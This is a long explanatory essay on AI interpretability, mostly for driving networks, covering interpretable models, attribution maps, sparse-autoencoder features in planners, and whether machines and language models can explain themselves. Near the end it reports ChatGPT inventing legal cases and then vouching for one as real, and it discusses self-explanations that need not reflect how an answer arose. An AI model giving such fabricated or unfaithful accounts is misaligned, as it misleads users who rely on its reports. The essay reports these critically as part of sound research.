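The van driver may also be asking whether there was anything worth braking for. Answering that requires an account of the world rather than of the model. The two accounts differed in a well-known medical case that Lipton retells. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This matched the data, in which asthma patients did die less often, but they did so because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat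 first would have taken that treatment away.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) connects the difference to who is asking. Computer scientists usually want to know how a model processes its inputs, while scientists in other fields want to know how its outputs relate to the phenomenon they study. An accident investigator needs to know both to judge whether the features the network relied on are related to danger.

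### Matching the account to the purpose

McDermid and colleagues list six purposes for which people seek explanations and argue that the purpose should determine the method. The table applies their list to the bag.

| Purpose | Who might ask | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Everyone | An account they can follow that admits its gaps |
| Compliance | A regulator, before approval | A global account, ideally from a model that is simulatable or decomposable |
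| Confidence | The operator, deciding whether to put the fleet on the road | A global account of what makes the cars brake |
| Consent and control | The passenger, during the braking | One short local explanation |
| Challenge | The van driver, afterwards | A faithful local explanation, such as a counterfactual |
| Continual improvement | Designers and investigators | Local and global accounts, including similar training images |

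McDermid and colleagues doubt that live explanations would be much use to drivers, but they make a better case for explanations before approval. In an example from intensive care, they trained two neural networks to predict when a patient could come off a ventilator. The networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time. A post-hoc method indicated that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on features a clinician would consider. They warn that a weight near zero does not prove a model free of bias, but a regulator can use it to decide what to ask about next.

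They also insist that an explanation of the system should include its developers' decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that with a limit of 0.5 the car would miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and brake for one bag in 20. With a limit of 0.3, it would miss one pedestrian in 5,000 and brake for one bag in four. The car braked for the bag, which scored 0.4, because its developers preferred the second set of errors. The van driver is entitled to ask whether the developers also considered the traffic behind. They should also be able to say why they chose their training images and whether these included litter.

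### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that people should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact, at least where the stakes are high. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In high-stakes decisions, people need to know what a model actually computes.
2. Post-hoc explanations cannot be relied on to tell them.
3. A model that is interpretable by design can, because its explanation is its own calculation.
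4. Such a model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one.
5. So people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Many researchers assume that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other. Rudin calls it a myth that they must, and criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows the trade-off as a smooth curve but is not based on any data.

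Her best-known counterexample concerns COMPAS, the program that ProPublica audited, which predicts rearrests from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It had a similar error rate to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

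CORELS finds such lists by making this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

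COMPAS is a rather weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Comparing interpretable models with standard machine-learning methods is more informative, and Rudin reports that the two are about equally accurate at predicting arrests.

She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

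More generally, Rudin expects good interpretable models to exist because a finite set of data often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This makes it reasonable to look for one, but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular task or that anyone can find it.

Finding an interpretable model also takes work. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes Rudin's view to be that the real trade-off is between interpretability and specialist labour. McDermid and colleagues are less convinced that choosing an interpretable model preserves accuracy. They consider such models less powerful than many alternatives, and think a more powerful model might be justified in a car if investigators can still analyse incidents afterwards.

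Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a rule would affect the car that braked for the bag only if someone can build an interpretable model that works from camera images.

### From tables of data to camera images

Rudin makes the strongest claim only for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone, so three rules about individual pixels would be short but useless.

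For images, Rudin therefore proposes a different kind of interpretability, based on how people explain what they see. A bird expert might point to a bird's head or throat and say that it looks like a sparrow's. A prototype network makes similar comparisons. It learns typical parts of each class from its training images, compares parts of a new image with them, and adds up the similarities to classify the image. Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

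Later tests were less favourable to the early versions. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compared a 2019 prototype network with an ordinary network on pictures of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. The prototype network scored lower on all five, by 1.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

Their own design, OPAL, does much better. It gives each class five slots. At every location in the image, all the slots compete, so a strong response from one weakens the others. Each slot then keeps only its strongest response, and the network picks the class with the best combined match. The explanation is the five patches where that class's slots responded most strongly. OPAL matched or beat ordinary networks in 39 of 45 comparisons, gained 2.94 points on average and never lost more than one point. Some of the largest gains came from weaker networks on pictures of cars, so the average slightly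 overstates its advantage. Even so, these results are good evidence against a general trade-off for this kind of task.

OPAL's explanations are more limited. It could show a patch of the plastic bag beside similar patches of white coats, which is more informative than a heat map. But an ordinary deep network still converts the image into the features the slots use, so an engineer would not know whether the colour, the folds or the outline made the patches similar.

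Other designs use named concepts instead of patches. The network scores an image for concepts such as "has wheels" or "has legs", then classifies it from those scores alone. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reduced the gap between such models and opaque ones to between 2.44% and 3.45%. The same paper found that a model could still classify images accurately when its concepts were random words. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model is decomposable, because a driving model could perform well even if its part labelled "rigid object" had nothing to do with rigidity.

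These tests are also easier than driving, since each photograph shows one main object and the network only has to name it. A car has to deal with many moving objects at once and then act. Research in medical imaging suggests that interpretability is hard to extend to harder tasks. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in that field, found explicit explanations in 17 of 22 studies that classified images, but in none of the 27 that divided an image into regions, a task closer to what a car needs to do.

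In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) changed the training of a single-camera driving network so that its internal features would respond to small, distinct regions of the image. The change raised its score on a public leaderboard for simulated driving from 58.56 to 70.74, placing it fourth of 31. The leader, which used five cameras and a laser scanner, scored 79.95.

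But "interpretable" here means only that the heat maps are better. In one simulated town, the highlighted areas covered 60% of the marked pedestrian areas, up from 7%. The network is no easier to simulate by hand, and its features still have no names. In the bag example, the network's makers would see more clearly which parts of the image influenced its output. Other researchers look for nameable features inside a driving network after training, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026).

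Rudin's claim about accuracy thus holds up well for photographs of single objects, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for driving. OPAL is also interpretable in a weaker sense than CORELS. A person can check the three CORELS rules in full, but can only look at OPAL's patches and judge whether they seem sensible.

### The objection that the terms lack a precise meaning

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that all these notions have enough in common to be useful, and argues that "interpretability" and related terms "lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms". Defining an interpretable algorithm as an understandable one does not help, because it is equally unclear whether one must understand the output, the workings that produced it, or the justification for it. Without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can tell whether a technical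 property such as having few rules captures it.

Krishnan's point about justification is especially hard to answer for neural networks. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". The description might be correct, but it would not give a reason for the answer. Similarly, an engineer could trace the signal from the bag's pixels to the brakes without showing that braking was sensible.

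Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree that researchers muddle the terms, but try to define them more clearly. They argue that neural networks are already explainable in the sense that philosophers of science use for any other phenomenon. The braking can be derived step by step from the image and the weights, and that derivation is an explanation even if its length and complexity make it harder to understand. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The complete calculation for the bag would be the original explanation, and "it responded to the pale, upright shape" might be an interpretation of it.

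That does not settle who it should be easier for. The most convincing reply to Krishnan is that the terms become precise once someone states who is asking and for what purpose. Lipton had already argued that every claim of interpretability should state which notion it uses. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), he points out that a linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but not in the sense that it explains what it depends on in the world. He says nearly the opposite is true of a human decision-maker.

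Interpretability can be measured once it is clear who wants the explanation and why. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving people an explanation and a new input, then asking them to predict the model's output. A car maker could show its engineers 100 new scenes with bags, boxes and children, and count how often they correctly predict whether the car will brake.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. For example, an engineer might sort 100 cases of hard braking into false alarms and real hazards. If she gets 70 right from the video alone and 82 with heat maps, the heat maps are worth 12 correct decisions to her, though they are worth nothing to a passenger who has no decision to make. Guo and colleagues also distinguish between what an ideal user could gain and what people gain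 in practice, since people may not use a good explanation.

Anyone who replies this way accepts part of Krishnan's case. "Interpretable" does not name a single property that a model has or lacks, so a regulation that simply required it would let manufacturers choose the easiest version. Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the terms. She recommends discussing the purposes directly, because an explanation may not be the only way to achieve them.

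Stating the purpose also does not ensure that developers will meet it. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which a policy required developers to write explanations for a healthcare system. In 66% of cases they failed to relate the explanations to how people would use the system, and the vast majority of the explanations did not suit patients or nurses. Stricter enforcement of the policy was associated with better results in relating explanations to use.

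## How much can be learned by looking inside a driving network

Suppose the car that braked for the plastic bag runs on an end-to-end model, so it has no separate detector whose score an engineer could look up. The engineer can still use attribution maps, which include the saliency maps described above, to score how much each pixel of the camera image affected the braking. The engineer can also search the numbers the network computes between the image and the brakes for ones that represent a pedestrian, a red light or a bag. This is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts cause its behaviour.

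Finding a part of a driving network that responds to pedestrians is easier than showing that this part makes the car brake. Showing that the search missed nothing dangerous is harder still. In 2026, several teams found such parts in experimental driving networks and showed that some of them affect the car's path, but nobody has shown that a search of this kind is complete.

### Scoring each pixel

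The simplest attribution map is a gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and S is the output to be explained, such as how hard the car brakes. E contains a score for each pixel, which is the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. If S were 0.8 times one pixel's value plus 0.1 times another's, their scores would be 0.8 and 0.1. A computer finds all the scores in one pass, using the same kind of calculation as in training but applying it to the pixels instead of the weights.

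A gradient only describes tiny changes. Imagine that braking increases with the brightness of a patch until the brightness reaches 1, and then levels off. If the patch has a brightness of 3, its gradient is zero, even though the car would not have braked for a black patch. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by comparing the image with a baseline x₀, which is often completely black:

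E(x) = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the real image. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the pixel's total change of 3 gives 1, which is how much the patch added to the braking.

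Other methods are meant to produce clearer maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Grad-CAM calculates gradients for a late layer that still has the rough layout of the image, so its map is coarser.

### What tests of attribution maps have found

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still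 visible after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Even an edge detector, which traces outlines without any access to the network, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps. So a crisp outline of the plastic bag in a heat map may reflect only the bag's sharp edges in the image.

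Whether a method passes these tests depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The 2018 results still show that a convincing map can be wrong, but they do not rule out guided backpropagation for every task.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It covers integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, because the scores from both must add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Suppose an engineer uses such scores to decide whether small changes to a pixel would affect the output. Then, for reasonably flexible networks:

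sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly identifying a pixel that matters, and specificity is the chance of correctly identifying one that does not, each measured on the network where it is lowest. By the theorem, these methods cannot be guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 on both.

The single patch shows why. Its score must equal the braking for the real image minus the braking for the black one. In some networks, braking might rise with the patch's brightness, then fall, then be rising steeply again at its actual brightness. If the braking there is the same as for a black patch, the score is zero. The engineer would conclude that the patch is irrelevant, although making it slightly brighter would make the car brake harder.

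Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on eight datasets, since a worst case need not be typical. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method tested did about as well as guessing. However, the image tests looked at individual pixels, and an engineer would usually ask about a whole object. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input many times and rerunning the model. A car maker that lowers the bag in the recorded images and runs the network again is already doing this.

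*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently. For example, one driving network might rely on the brake lights of the car in front, while a retrained version might rely more on the distance to that car. An accurate ranking for the first network would then be wrong for the retrained version, so the maker would have to repeat the analysis after every update.

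Newer maps do contain real information. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divided images into 196 patches and blanked them out one by one, starting with either the most or the least important according to the map. If the map is accurate, the network should lose confidence much faster when the most important patches go first. The score is the difference between the two confidence curves, and a random order would score about zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, four methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38.

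But blanking out patches also creates images unlike any the network was trained on, so it may lose confidence because of the blanks themselves as well as because of what they cover. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that filling the patches with a fixed value can distort such tests, and that the results also depend on patch size.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found that the design of one driving network produced high heat-map scores in the centre of the image, whatever the image showed, which could hide the real signal. Heat maps are also bad at showing features that have no location, such as weather or lighting, and at showing that something is absent. For example, that network gives its best score for obeying traffic lights when there is no traffic light, so a map has nothing to highlight.

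### Splitting a network's activity into features

Even a perfect attribution map would show only where the important pixels are. To find out what information the network extracts from them, researchers look at its internal activity. Individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. This probably happens because networks store more features than they have units.

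A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a small number of active features. In the version that most recent work on driving builds on, it consists of two steps:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

Here x is no longer the image but the driving network's activity at one point, such as a list of 384 numbers. To build and use the autoencoder, researchers do the following:

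1. They run the driving network on many recorded scenes and store x for each.
2. The encoder multiplies x by the weights W_enc, which gives every feature a score. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. The result is the sparse code z.
3. The decoder multiplies z by the weights W_dec to rebuild the activity. In effect, each feature has a fixed pattern, and the decoder adds up the patterns of the active features.
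4. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.
5. People look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and try to name it.

Nobody specifies which features the autoencoder should find, and a feature may not match anything people have a word for. When people name a feature, they are guessing from the scenes they looked at. A feature that is active whenever there are pedestrians might be responding to zebra crossings.

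Researchers can check whether a feature affects driving by changing it. They suppress feature i by setting zᵢ to 0, or amplify it as follows:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ)

Here sᵢ reflects how much the feature normally varies, and α is the strength of the change. The researchers then rebuild the activity, feed it into the rest of the driving network and check whether the planned path changes.

Other researchers train the driving network to output reasons for its actions. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, designed one that selects from four actions and 21 reasons, such as a green traffic light. The part that selects the reasons receives the chosen action as an input, so its reasons could match those that people gave without being what led to the action.

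### A planner with a single camera

For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University built a small planner and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data. It receives an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each would be from the path the human driver took, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Its chosen paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, slightly closer than those of three comparable planners.

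The sparse autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at a time. The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and obtained four clusters. One was most active when the car was turning left, another when it was turning right, and the other two when it was going straight, one at low speed and one at high speed. By checking which cluster was most active, they could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether the instruction was straight, left or right.

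This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. The result shows only that the autoencoder preserved this information and organised it neatly. Most of the scenes also involved driving straight. The accuracies of 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right together imply a share of between 78 and 89%, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often.

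How the features depend on the image matters more for safety, because the planner can detect a pedestrian only through the image. Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and with two histories, one for a stationary car and one for a moving car. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and the image in combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds did not depend on the image. These shares depend on the test conditions, and even a small contribution from the image can determine whether the car stops. But they show that a feature can look meaningful while mostly repeating the instruction and history given to the planner.

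The researchers then edited images and left the other inputs unchanged. A language model suggested edits for 615 of 1,000 scenes, including turning a green light red in 193, adding a pedestrian in 145 and adding a stop sign in 46. In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. Because only the image differed, this is good evidence that the planner responded to it.

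Some edits gave results that were hard to interpret. In one, the image editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so nobody could tell which change the planner had responded to. In another, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. The paper counts this as a failure of the editing method, but it could equally be a fault in the planner, and a car maker would want to investigate it.

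The last step was to amplify individual features. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, amplifying it should make the car brake. Amplification changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.172. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes this planner brake.

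Some features had a strong and consistent effect. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. Yet this feature belongs to the cluster for driving straight at high speed, whose most typical scenes involve slightly less braking than average. An engineer relying on the cluster's label would not have guessed that amplifying the feature increases braking.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small add-on to correct the planner's estimates, which reduced the error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The reduction was 2.74% with an add-on that used the raw activity instead, and 2.86% with one whose encoder was trained from scratch. The sparse features therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement was possible without them. The improvement also doesn't show that the features are named correctly.

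### Suppressing features that make driving worse

Motzkus and Bernhard worked with GTRS, a larger research planner that gives each possible path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, making progress and so on. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring stage. To find out which features affect which scores, they replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each score changed:

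influence of feature i on score h = average of |h(z) − h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

Several features were active when there was a car ahead, and differed in how they responded to its distance, type and colour. One of them also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often stop close together at lights and the network learned to associate the two. A network that relied on this association might do well in recorded traffic but badly when its own car is first in the queue. Kroll's reviewers, who look at a system's purpose and results, could easily miss this kind of weakness.

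The researchers also removed the rear camera image from another planner, iPad, and nothing changed. Someone reading the specification would have assumed that the planner used that image.

They then suppressed three features in GTRS that seemed to harm several scores. The table shows the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Before | After |
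|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The benchmark calculated these scores independently of the network's own estimates, so they are evidence that the three features affect driving. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder and less with it, so the improvement over the original planner is 0.069 rather than 0.097. A different autoencoder with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with no features suppressed, so some of the gain might come from altering the network in a way that happened to help.

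The car also made less progress, and a more cautious car will usually have fewer collisions. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effect on the scores, not because they stood for a recognisable mistake. Suppressing them made this planner safer on the benchmark, but an engineer still could not say what the planner had been getting wrong.

### Preventing simulated crashes

The most direct test is to take a crash and see whether changing a feature prevents it. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop and decide what to do. It uses blocks of up to four related features instead of single ones, because an object such as a car may not fit into one feature.

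The researchers searched recorded scenes for cases in which a model's planned path would have hit another vehicle, and picked 16 simulated crashes. For each, they looked for a change to one or two blocks that would prevent the collision, then repeated the test twice with different random noise. The changes prevented the collision in all three runs in 11 of the 16 cases. The car also passed every other check, such as staying on the road and driving comfortably, in all three runs in only six cases.

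In one case, the car was about to hit a box truck. After a change to a block that responds to the rear of cars, the car arrived about half a second later, with hardly any sideways movement, and missed the truck. Three random changes within the same block did not prevent the crash, so the direction of the change mattered. In another case, removing a block associated with roads prevented a collision with a delivery truck, but so did one of three random alternatives.

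The change also worked when the researchers applied it outside the part of the image that showed the truck, so its success does not establish that the first model had underestimated the truck. The change was about ten times as large as the model's entire original activity at that point, and a change that large can alter the car's path without revealing what normally controls it. For each crash, Tao and colleagues had tried many changes and kept those that worked, using scenes from the same data they had used to train the autoencoders. Their results show that internal changes can prevent specific crashes, but not that the same changes would prevent new ones or leave ordinary driving unharmed.

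### What a search could miss

Anyone approving a network on the basis of its features would have to know that none of them is dangerous. These methods cannot yet show this, partly because a sparse autoencoder does not capture everything. In SimWAM, the world model from both truck cases, Tao and colleagues' blocks left out about a third of the variation in the activity. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in GTRS, but inserting it still lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.50. The missing 0.5% evidently contained something the planner needed, and it could just as well contain something harmful.

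Information about an important object may also be spread over many features. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests, the best single block for locating roads scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best for cars scored only 0.32 and the best for traffic lights 0.05. By combining the blocks, the researchers could tell red lights from green ones 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The model therefore contained some information about the colour of the lights, but an engineer looking for a single "traffic light" block would have been unlikely to find one.

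Rare features are a particular problem, because many dangerous situations are rare. When Gagvani and colleagues formed their clusters, they left out 125 of the 384 features because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of the 106,360 scenes, or about 530. This cutoff made sense for finding reliable patterns, but it would probably exclude a feature that responds to a child in a white raincoat. Of the 125 features, 44 were not active in any test scene, so nobody could name them from those scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

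Inspecting a driving network can therefore give stronger evidence that it is dangerous than that it is safe. If engineers find a feature that makes a car speed up towards pedestrians, and confirm its effect by changing it, they have a strong reason to keep the car off the road. If they find nothing, they have learned much less, because they have no complete list of the network's features or of the scenes that might activate them. With the ACAS Xu table, engineers could check every situation.

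All three studies also used research planners and recorded scenes. Gagvani and colleagues compared planned paths with the path a human driver had taken, so a bad plan never affected the next image. In Tao and colleagues' simulations, the car followed a single four-second plan without revising it, and the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths whatever it did. In traffic, a car that drifts 20 cm to the left sees a slightly different scene a moment later and plans again, while the driver beside it may brake or swerve. Suppressing a feature could prevent one collision and cause another a few seconds later, and these tests would not show the second collision. To rely on these methods, a manufacturer would have to apply them to the network in its own cars, test the changes in simulations where other road users react, and repeat the work whenever it retrained the network.

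## What explanation requires of a machine without general intelligence

When an autonomous vehicle brakes for a plastic bag, the driver of the van behind wants one answer about why it braked. A list of every feature in the vehicle's neural network would not help the driver, even if engineers could name them all. A person or a machine has to choose which answer to give. People routinely do this for each other, but whether a machine can do it depends on what the task involves.

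In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person.

One finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. "Why did the car brake?" may mean "rather than drive on" or "rather than swerve". The detector's score of 0.4 explains why the car did not drive on, but not why it did not swerve, which may have been because of a cyclist in the next lane.

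People also pick one or two causes from a potentially endless list. The car braked partly because its brakes worked, but nobody would mention that. People find causes more satisfying than statistics, so telling the van driver that the car brakes for one bag in four would not help much. They also fit the explanation to what they think the listener believes. If the van driver thinks a child ran into the road, the most useful thing to say is that there was no child.

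Miller focuses on everyday explanations of particular events. A regulator who wants to know how a car will behave everywhere it may drive needs a different kind of explanation.

### The argument from general intelligence

These findings suggest an argument that today's autonomous systems cannot explain themselves:

1. To explain a decision to people is to tell them why it happened rather than the alternative they have in mind, using the few causes that matter to them.
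2. Whoever does this must understand both the situation and the listener.
3. A machine without general AI understands neither.
4. So such a machine cannot explain its decisions.
5. So anyone who calls it explainable is either wrong or means something less by the word.

The neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance fit the third premise well. They turn a few numbers about two aircraft into five scores, and nothing in them represents the operator on the ground or what that operator expected the aircraft to do.

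*Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, defends a version of this argument. It claims that researchers in explainable AI redefined "explanation" because they could not get explanations out of trained models. It says these researchers generate a rationale after the output instead of finding out how the system arrived at it, so the rationale may have no causal connection with the output. The paper argues that to explain anything, systems must "first of all understand what they are doing".

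The charge of redefinition is partly fair, since it fits the game-playing program that used a second model to put its strategy into words, but not an engineer who lowers the bag in the recorded images and runs the car's own network again. Nirenburg and colleagues also call "explanation" a "suitcase word", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many different meanings, which implies that it had no single original meaning to replace.

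Their own solution is an agent that combines learned software with a base of explicit knowledge and plans. In their demonstration, two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, look for keys that a man called Danny has lost in his apartment:

1. The ground vehicle converts Danny's typed request into a formal representation of its meaning and selects a plan for finding lost objects.
2. The plan requires it to know what the object is, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. The request covers only what the object is, so the vehicle asks Danny about the rest.
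3. It proposes a search to the drone, which accepts. Each robot searches zone by zone and reports the results to the other.
4. The ground vehicle finds the keys and reports this to the drone, then to Danny.

On-screen panels show these steps in English. Anyone who wonders why the vehicle asked what the keys looked like can see that the plan required it. The trace is faithful because it translates steps that the program carried out. The program also words its reports differently for each listener. The robots work with compass directions, so "north of the couch" suits the drone, while most people would prefer "behind the couch".

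This system is far from general AI, yet it can explain some of its decisions well. If it understands lost keys and its two listeners well enough to do that, the third premise is false. If it understands nothing and only follows its designers' rules, the second premise is false for the machine, because the designers supplied the understanding in advance.

However, the panels leave out everything that depends on machine learning, including what drives the robots' movements and how they recognise what their sensors pick up. If the ground vehicle had mistaken a toy for the keys, the panel would have shown a sensible decision to report the find, but not why the vehicle made the mistake. Many of the hardest questions about autonomous cars concern mistakes of this kind.

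### What "explainable" can mean for a narrow machine

If "explainable" has to mean something less, it could mean that the machine produces a readable trace like the one in Danny's apartment. It can do this only if the software works in steps that people can follow, which rules out an end-to-end model.

Explanation could mean that the machine records a cause. If a car brakes for a bag, the log might show that the detector gave the bag a score of 0.4 and that the limit for braking was 0.3. An investigator can rely on such an entry, and it takes almost no storage. But it explains only why the car braked rather than drove on. Explaining why it did not brake more gently would take a different entry, which the designers may not have thought to record.

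A machine can also choose from a fixed menu of answers, such as "Braking for pedestrian" and "Braking for red light". The designers decide in advance which causes to mention and guess what passengers will want to know. This works for common events, but the menu is unlikely to include "Braking for plastic bag". If the detector mistook a bag for a pedestrian, the screen would probably show "Braking for pedestrian", which matches the detector's output but would mislead a passenger.

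Finally, a person can explain on the machine's behalf. An engineer can ask what the van driver expected the car to do, run the recorded scene again without the bag, and decide what to mention. This fits all of Miller's findings and Kroll's view that the people who choose a system should answer for it. But it takes hours or days, and the engineer needs records and tools that show what the network responded to.

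A language model could do this job faster. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), one trained system drives a taxi and a language model decides whether to explain the taxi's manoeuvres. The language model receives the passenger's latest request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, including the speed limit, the vehicle ahead and the next traffic light. It is instructed to explain only if the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request for a safety reason, for example if the taxi slows down after the passenger asked it to go faster.

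This is a good way to learn which alternative the passenger has in mind, because the passenger states it in the request. But none of these inputs describes how the driving system chose the manoeuvre. The language model might mention a pedestrian crossing because a sensible driver would have slowed down for it, even if the driving system had slowed down because of a shadow.

### Language models that explain their own answers

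Large language models are the hardest case for the third premise. They can generate clarifying questions, compare what happened with what a person expected, and reword an answer for a child. Whether or not this counts as understanding, their explanations can have the form Miller describes, but they may not be true.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanations of its own answers cannot be accounts of the mechanism that produced them. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar says this new run has no access to the weights, training data or internal activity that produced the answer, which a true account of the mechanism would have to draw on. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation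 in a single prompt may improve the answer, but in his view it does not solve this problem.

His example is a group of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and named two legal databases that supposedly contained it. The reply came from the same process as the invented case, so it was not an independent check.

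Sarkar goes too far in saying that a language model cannot give a true account of how it produced an answer. Standard language models keep intermediate results for the text so far and use them to write each new word. Some information about how the model produced its answer may therefore be available when it writes the explanation, although nothing ensures that the explanation reflects it accurately. Sarkar notes that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely describe the mechanism either, yet still serve everyday purposes. He would keep exoplanations as a way to make users think. A chatbot could say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

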